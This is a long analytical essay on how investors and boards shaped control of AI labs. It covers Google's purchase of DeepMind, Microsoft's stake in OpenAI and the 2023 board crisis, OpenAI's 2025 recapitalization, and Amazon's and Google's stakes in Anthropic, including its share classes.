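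The talks continued for three more years. During that time, Larry Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive, in December 2019, and Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Google at about the same time. Page had championed the purchase and, with Sergey Brin, held most of Alphabet's votes. Whatever he had promised in person in 2014, DeepMind's founders now had to negotiate with Sundar Pichai, who ran both Google and Alphabet.

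In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes Olson's report that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Seven years earlier, the founders had asked for a neutral board to oversee what Google did with their work. DeepMind said publicly that the two sides had explored different structures over the years and that it had both "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

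By then DeepMind had little bargaining power left. In January 2014 its founders could still refuse to sell, and they had a second bidder, or had recently had one. After the sale, they could mainly threaten to leave and take researchers with them. That would have hurt Google, but it was hard to carry out. English courts enforce reasonable limits on joining a competitor, and anyone who left would have had to find computing power elsewhere. The victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 did not help much either, because it made DeepMind's researchers more valuable to Google but also gave Google more reason to keep the company.

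### DeepMind inside Google

Google covered DeepMind's losses for years while the lab worked on problems with no quick payoff, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, the system it built for that task, earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google's money also gave DeepMind some protection from commercial pressure. When Axios asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he felt pushed to earn money through sources such as advertising, he said there was no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, which had no such parent, was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year. Defenders of the sale could fairly argue that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise the same money from less patient investors.

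Google grew impatient after ChatGPT appeared, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research lab in California. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the merger was meant to "significantly accelerate" progress. Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which on paper gave him a second lab, but the unit now had to build Gemini, the model on which Google's AI products depend. The merger also made the old bargain harder to apply, because a rule about "DeepMind's technology" is much less clear for a model that two merged labs built together on Google's computers than for technology made by a separate company in London.

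Google DeepMind published its own safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for instance by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The company says it will test for these levels and will tighten security or restrict release when a model reaches one. Google can change the framework, and did so twice in 2025. Also in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit, promising among other things to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

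The first prominent dispute over that promise concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome" in Fortune. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that August from the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments. Google had described the March release as experimental and said that it was keeping its promises. The label is a weak excuse, because members of the public were already using the model and calling it experimental did not reduce the harm it could do. However, no one has shown that the delay concealed a dangerous test result. The lawmakers could embarrass the company but could not enforce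 the commitments, which were voluntary.

The military dispute relates more directly to what the founders reportedly asked for in 2014. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The safety researcher Alex Turner, who had tried to stop the deal, was among those who left. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the deal allows essentially any use the government wants, including autonomous weapons. It calls the episode "a cautionary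 tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

The post is right about how much changed between 2014 and 2026. It is less clear that Google overruled Hassabis, who had publicly endorsed working with governments a year before the deal. A founder's views can change, and there may then be no one else left who could have objected. If the ban was a promise to the founders personally, they could waive it without asking the staff who had joined because of it.

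In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Pichai and Hassabis announced a change of leadership at Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs its daily operations from California. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

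Google was in a weak position when it made the change. Its most powerful Gemini model was months late, and The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes how the split between London and California slowed decisions. In one week in June, Google also lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake. Jeff Dean, the unit's chief scientist, left to start a company on the day Hassabis changed jobs, though Google says the two moves were unconnected.

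Staff in London were unsure whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Several engineers feared that the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputed this in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), saying that London remained central and that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. Hassabis is staying in London, where Google recently unveiled a new office. Kavukcuoglu also comes from within DeepMind, where he founded the deep learning team. Not everyone in London regretted the change. A former employee complained in Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis was "known but not seen" among the people building Gemini.

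The reshuffle changed little legally, because Google had been able to replace DeepMind's leaders since 2014. The firewall the engineers had in mind was mostly Hassabis's personal influence. His standing with Pichai and the public made some decisions harder for Google to take, but he is now less involved in daily decisions about Gemini.

A smaller move a few weeks later may matter more for safety. Google decided to transfer DeepMind's responsible AI team of about 90 people to its global affairs department, which also handles lobbying and public policy. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Moving reviewers out of the group that builds a model can make them more independent of it, but a department that defends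 the company in public has its own reasons to dislike bad news. The effect will depend on whether the team can still see models early and delay a release.

### Terms that someone could have enforced

The founders got a promise from Google when they had the most power to demand one, but they do not seem to have given anyone outside Google a practical way to enforce it. After the sale, Alphabet controlled DeepMind, so DeepMind was unlikely to sue its parent for breaking a contract between them. Investors such as Tallinn had been paid and had left. The founders could perhaps have sued as sellers, but they worked for Google, and a court would have had trouble calculating their personal losses from an ethics board's failure to meet.

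The parties could have used better tools available under English law. Under a 1999 statute, a contract can give a person or group that did not sign it the right to enforce it, as long as the contract identifies them. The founders could have named a university or a charity. They could also have created a special share in DeepMind's articles, its basic rules, and given it to an outside trust, while Alphabet owned everything else. Under English company law, such a share can carry a veto over listed decisions, such as a transfer of the company's intellectual property, and the articles can make that veto very hard to remove without the holder's consent.

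A judge could also have applied some of the promises more easily than others. A duty to appoint outside members by a certain date, publish their names and hold four meetings a year is simple to check. So is a ban on contracts with armed forces, provided it covers any model built with DeepMind's staff or code, not only those the London company makes alone. Control of AGI "whenever it may be created" is much harder to check, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. A workable clause would need a test that does not depend on that term and a referee both sides accept. It would also need to specify who holds the finished model, since sole control would be of little use to a board if the software ran only in its opponent's data centers.

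Even good terms would have had limits. A veto can stop a sale or a license, but it can't make an owner keep funding research it no longer controls, and Unilever's treatment of Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can work around a board that has rights but no staff. A remedy fixed in advance would have helped, such as a large payment to a named charity or a right for the trust to license the technology elsewhere if Google broke the terms. Google might have refused these terms in 2014, or offered less money. But the purchase was small for a company of its size, and the founders had apparently already accepted a lower price for a weaker promise.

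Publishing the terms would have been the easiest safeguard. The FTC could warn Facebook about WhatsApp because WhatsApp had made its privacy promises publicly to its users. DeepMind's founders negotiated Google's promise of an ethics board in private, so when the board failed to appear, journalists could only ask who was on it, and Google did not have to answer.

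## Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

DeepMind's founders sold their company and then spent years trying to regain some control. OpenAI's nonprofit parent instead kept legal control and sold Microsoft a share of future profits, the use of its technology and the right to host it. Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board, but when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, Microsoft helped reverse the decision within five days.

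### What Microsoft got for its money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Donations could not cover the computing power its researchers wanted, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and sold investors a claim on its profits.

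OpenAI capped that claim. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that any profit above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company limited returns because it might otherwise be tempted to chase profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

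Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, largely because it feared Google. A month earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had told colleagues in an email that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. The deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft later obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and a share of its revenue.

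Unusually, the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached that point. In theory, the directors could therefore deny their largest investor access to new technology just as its investment became most valuable. The clause kept the most powerful systems out of an investor's control, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to insist on a demanding definition. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement between the two companies defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit, although profit is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

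OpenAI's mission substantially changed the terms of Microsoft's investment. The company put in billions without a board seat and with a cap on its returns, and OpenAI warned all its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft's influence came from OpenAI's dependence on it. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft provided much of its investment as computing credits over time, so it could slow their delivery. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models also gave it working knowledge of them, so it could carry on if OpenAI collapsed.

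Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to approve risky releases, but in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this when a former OpenAI researcher told the *New York Times* about it in 2024, but later confirmed it.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

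OpenAI's directors had a strong legal basis for removing Sam Altman as chief executive. A majority of a nonprofit's board can replace its chief executive, and these directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, so investors' losses did not make the decision improper. WilmerHale, an outside law firm, later reviewed the decision and concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

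The directors had much less practical power. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Almost all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave OpenAI credible. Researchers who leave a lab usually lose access to its models and to the computers they need, but Microsoft had both. Its licence would have let the group continue much of the work, and it could have employed them without a profit cap or a nonprofit board above them. If the directors replaced Altman with a more cautious chief executive, they would now lose him and most of the staff to an ordinary for-profit company. If he returned to OpenAI, a board could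 still oversee him.

The directors could still have refused. According to the staff's letter, they had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true if OpenAI's work had ended with the company, but the work would have moved to Microsoft.

Altman returned late on Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman had to accept an investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

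### The approach to Anthropic and the promise to assist a rival

During those five days, OpenAI's directors also reportedly asked Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded the competing lab Anthropic, whether he would replace Altman and merge the two companies. He declined. Accounts differ on who proposed the merger. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a call between the board and Anthropic's leaders. He said that he had opposed the merger and that it failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

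A merger would have put OpenAI under people who had left it partly over safety. But it would not have solved the board's immediate problem, because the staff wanted Altman back and could still have gone to Microsoft.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions.

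The 2023 talks did not fulfill this promise. OpenAI was ahead at the time, and its directors wanted a new leader more than they wanted to help a faster rival. Nobody has yet invoked the clause, and it would be hard to apply. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and safety-minded enough, and the two companies would then have to work out the terms case by case. An agreement by one leading company to stop competing with another could also break antitrust law. OpenAI's staff and investors also have more to lose now, since they hold shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars that would fall in value if OpenAI stopped competing.

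As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI promised Delaware that it would use the Charter's principles, which gives a state official some basis for asking about the clause. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave the clause out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a broader shift towards emphasizing the economic benefits of AI.

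### Musk's offer for the nonprofit

In December 2024, after the crisis, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit parent's control by turning the subsidiary into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, as the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain points out. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange for giving up control, so someone had to estimate what that control was worth.

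Critics feared the price would be too low. Buyers normally pay a premium for control of a company, and Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that this premium alone was worth at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025).

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. Musk had left the board in 2018, was suing the company, and owned a competing lab, xAI. His lawyers said the group would withdraw its offer if OpenAI stayed a charity. The directors unanimously rejected the bid within days and said OpenAI was not for sale.

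OpenAI's directors were free to reject Elon Musk's bid because the nonprofit had no shareholders who might be owed the best price. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and they could reasonably doubt that a competitor's owner would serve it. OpenAI later called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its business.

Musk's $97.4 billion bid could make the restructuring more expensive even if he did not expect it to win. The directors could reject any offer, whatever the price. But if they then gave OpenAI's investors control for much less than Musk had offered, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets, would have had good reason to ask why. The bid was about 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had last valued all of OpenAI.

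The effect of Musk's bid on the outcome is unclear. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and that October the nonprofit kept control and received shares worth more than Musk had offered. However, Delaware had begun its review four months before the bid, and OpenAI's total value had risen to about $500 billion by October, which is enough to explain why the shares were worth more than the offer. The nonprofit's 26% stake was also a far smaller share of the company than Musk's offer had implied at the earlier valuation.

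In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and then building a business for private gain, and he also named Microsoft as a defendant. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, after former directors had testified that Altman misled them. The verdict removed the most serious private threat to the new structure, but the attorneys general can still act if OpenAI breaks its commitments to them.

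### The recapitalization of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Microsoft (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

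Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, emphasized in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that the nonprofit had given up most of its interest in OpenAI's profits.

Arithmetic shows why they disagree. Let *T* be the total OpenAI ever pays its owners and *K* the most that investors and staff could have received under the old caps. If the nonprofit was to be paid last, it would have received *T* − *K*, or nothing if *T* never exceeded *K*. It now receives about 0.26*T*, ignoring the warrant and later share issues. The two amounts are equal when *T* is about 1.35 times *K*. The nonprofit therefore gained from the exchange if OpenAI becomes a moderate success, but lost if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders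 thought AGI might make it, which is the case they designed the caps for.

The foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares let it appoint and remove every director. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself or its major assets, or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, gives other shares a vote on directors. The foundation could therefore block Microsoft or anyone else from buying OpenAI outright, even if every other shareholder wanted the sale.

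The foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. This requirement gives the attorney general no veto, but it does leave time to go to court. The foundation's directors may also give up the Class N shares, again after notice. The main protection against a sale is therefore the directors' judgment.

The safety conditions are stricter than any DeepMind's founders are known to have obtained. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not profit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of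 the company's board.

Whether directors may weigh profit depends largely on what counts as a safety issue. Releasing a model that might help build a weapon clearly counts, but spending less on testing or promising customers an early launch date could look like a commercial decision. The company's board will often decide for itself which kind of decision it is making.

Most of that board's members also sit on the foundation board that is supposed to supervise it. California required the foundation to have only one director besides Kolter who was not on the company's board, and gave it a year to comply. The OpenAI Foundation met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and for the US government, and also put him on the safety committee. That still left nine of the foundation's eleven directors on both boards, as the critical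 review *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out, so those nine would be on both sides of any dispute between the foundation and the company.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors tried to impose the nonprofit's values on the business. Weissman overlooked this attempt when telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed them. The overlap of the boards makes another attempt less likely, but the foundation could quickly change that by appointing different directors.

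*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) describes OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, which critics have emphasized. Fried thinks the change matters little because the states still require the foundation to put safety first. He is probably right about the law, but staff could take the removal as a sign of the company's priorities.

### The end of the AGI clause

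OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for the recapitalization, so the two companies renegotiated their contract at the same time. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

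The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. By then Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had agreed to use Amazon's chips. Microsoft had objected without going to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The main changes, as Microsoft (2026) announced them, were these:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
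| Where OpenAI may sell | Developer access only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |

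The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) read the new terms the same way and noted that only two months earlier, the companies had jointly stated that the process for determining AGI remained the same. The 2025 contract also let Microsoft see OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It is still unclear whether Microsoft keeps this right, because Microsoft did not mention it in the April announcement.

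The AGI clause had already lost most of its protective effect in October 2025, when the companies extended Microsoft's licence to models made after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". Neither company has explained publicly what those guardrails are. The clause had become a commercial nuisance to both sides, because billions of dollars depended on the meaning of "AGI", which experts define differently. But it was the only term in the partnership that would have taken the most powerful models away from an investor, and OpenAI gave it up in return for commercial freedom.

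Microsoft has less leverage over OpenAI than it had in 2023, when OpenAI could not easily switch to another cloud provider, but its financial interest is larger. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it earned from Xbox. Each company would be badly hurt if the other failed. A single investor would now find it harder to repeat Microsoft's role in November 2023, but OpenAI's staff would have more well-funded companies to join.

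### Did the guardians do too little or too much?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the crisis as a sign that a written mission cannot withstand financial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a decent company because it plans to raise profits by behaving worse. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each holds too few shares to affect the result, so each sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and behave worse before any bid arrives.

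OpenAI had blocked this route by not letting its investors elect directors or sell control to a bidder. The chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", people and companies that a lab cannot do without and that also own a claim on its profits, such as its researchers and its cloud supplier. They can push a lab towards profit without votes, by threatening to leave or to withhold what it needs. By this reasoning, lawyers who weaken shareholders' votes to protect a lab's mission are guarding against the wrong people.

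The timing of the crisis supports the argument. OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. But many employees had other reasons to want him back. They liked him, the board had barely explained its decision, and colleagues were signing the letter by the hundred. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many would have accepted Altman's removal if they had owned no shares.

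The theory may also be too narrow because it looks mainly at shares in the lab itself. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023. *OpenAI Report Card* collects evidence from Musk's trial that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. *OpenAI Report Card* was compiled by campaigners against OpenAI's structure, and a stake in a supplier does not prove that a director voted for the wrong reason. Still, limits on staff shares would not remove conflicts of this kind.

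Fried and Reiter draw the opposite lesson. They argue that OpenAI's directors did too much, the same charge they make against Ben & Jerry's directors. In their view, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors and also damaged safety. Altman kept his job, the directors most concerned about safety lost theirs, and leading safety researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

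Their account assumes that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly for safety reasons. WilmerHale's review concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, led to the decision. The board that replaced those directors commissioned the review, so it is not conclusive, but the directors' own public explanation was also about candor. If they acted mainly because they thought their chief executive was misleading them, they were doing what any board is supposed to do, and the case is weaker evidence of the dangers of mission guardians.

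The damage is also less clear than at Ben & Jerry's. The crisis frightened investors for a weekend, but within a year they valued OpenAI at almost twice as much. Some of the safety researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders had done three years earlier without a boardroom crisis. Fried and Reiter have a stronger case that the directors damaged their own position, because the directors lost their seats and made their successors more cautious about challenging Altman.

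Both arguments can be partly right, because Fried and Reiter ask how ready guardians are to act, while the drift argument is about whether guardians can make their decisions last. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors were ready to act but could not keep their decision in place.

More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that in September the company ruled out a listing that year, citing safety concerns. A company driven only by its shareholding staff would have been keen to list, but a delay can also have commercial reasons. Fried expects the pressure to return. He told Gioino that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if the foundation's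 powers lower the price investors will pay.

The two arguments lead to different remedies. Fried and Reiter favor a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. OpenAI's investors had no such right in 2023, yet the directors were gone within a week. A kill switch would have made their removal quicker and less dangerous for the company, but it would not have helped directors who had good reason to dismiss a chief executive. To keep the lab running afterward, those directors would have needed computing power that no single investor controlled and enough staff willing to stay.

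## Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They needed funding on a similar scale to OpenAI's and took much of it from Amazon and Google, which received non-voting shares. Anthropic gets its computing power from several competing companies, which gives it an independence from any single supplier that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

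### Money in stages

Amazon and Google each paid part of their money up front and promised more on conditions. The sums below are in billions of dollars.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested by January 2025 | 8 | 2.55 |
| Paid at once under new deals, spring 2026 | 5 | 10 |
| Promised on conditions under those deals | up to 20 | up to 30 |
| Since drawn from that promise | 5 (May 2026) | 10 (May 2026), 10 (November 2026) |
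| Still available | 15 (July 2026) | 10 (November 2026) |

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's commitments at up to $33 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, puts the undrawn amount at $15 billion and adds that the commitment expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029 to draw the money. Anthropic's May draw on Google's commitment is inferred from the balance that remained afterwards. Google's latest $10 billion bought shares alongside the public offering. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), this reduced the amount Anthropic can still request to $10 billion, from $20 billion.

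In October 2026, Anthropic published many of the contracts as exhibits to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets and that Amazon's conditions involve units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the numbers, so outsiders don't know how much growth the money depends on.

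Revenue targets could influence safety decisions without anyone at Google giving an order. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for more testing, it would lose sales and might also miss a target. Missing a target would matter less now than in the spring, because Anthropic is no longer short of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private share sale. Google's last $10 billion is about 4% of the combined total.

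Both investors also accepted limits on their ownership of the company. According to Rijo, Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%. Court filings that the *New York Times* obtained in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14%, could own at most 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings. Such ceilings stop an investor from gradually becoming the dominant owner, and would limit its voting power if its shares ever gained votes.

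It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's safety reputation helped it win these terms. The founders wanted independence for the sake of the mission, and Amazon and Google could hardly refuse because both needed a counterweight to Microsoft and OpenAI. But Microsoft had also accepted a multibillion-dollar stake in OpenAI without a vote, and non-voting shares suit a large technology company that wants to avoid a competition review. Google also made a large paper gain. It bought its spring shares at a $350 billion valuation, and on May 28 Anthropic (2026) announced that new investors had bought shares at a $965 billion valuation.

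### Supplier, creditor and distributor

Anthropic spends money from Amazon and Google on computing power, much of which it buys from those two companies. It trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPU chips. It also uses Nvidia chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the S-1. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Rijo's companion article attributes $269 billion of contracts to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

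Even without voting rights in Anthropic, a supplier can deliver late, raise its price at renewal or give scarce chips to another customer. Claude already runs on three kinds of chip, so Anthropic could respond by moving some work elsewhere, but that would be expensive. PitchBook (2026) estimated that it would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion to leave its contract with SpaceX, which is neither its oldest nor its closest supplier.

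Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power for years ahead probably constrain it more than any threat from a supplier. It has to keep selling more of Claude to pay for them. The contracts could therefore cause amoral drift even if Amazon and Google never pushed for growth, since Anthropic would still owe the same bills during a long pause in sales.

The chip company Broadcom is the clearest example of a supplier that could also become a creditor. It helps Google make TPUs and leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Under an agreement dated March 31, 2026, Anthropic may pay that rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so $1 billion of rent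 would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. According to Zinner, Broadcom then bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing.

A creditor's influence over a borrower is usually small but grows greatly if the borrower cannot pay on time. Broadcom and the cloud companies would therefore have the most influence over Anthropic in a downturn, when Anthropic would also find it hardest to turn down business for safety reasons.

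Amazon and Google also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Many large companies prefer to buy it there because they already have a contract and data with one of the two. FTC staff found that a distributor can influence when a model comes out. Both companies also make competing models that they could promote to the same customers.

But Amazon and Google could lose a lot of money by harming Anthropic. AllMind notes that Amazon's July report included a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its holding. Augment cites a finding by *Fortune* that such revaluations accounted for roughly half of both companies' recent AI profit gains. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic sought in its listing, a 12% stake would be worth $168 billion.

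Neither company could easily put the kind of pressure on Anthropic's board that Microsoft put on OpenAI's. Google could offer Anthropic's researchers jobs and computers, but presumably not a licence to Claude like the one Microsoft had to OpenAI's models. If Anthropic had a dispute with one company, it could turn to the other, which would welcome the extra business.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic gave its investors, founders, trustees and staff different powers when it went public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole.

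| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but together at most 49.9% of general votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
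| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

Class A is the only class on sale to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any stockholder vote or board election, "regardless of how they vote". Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, these shares make up roughly 10% of the company, so the founders have somewhat more than 50.1% of general votes.

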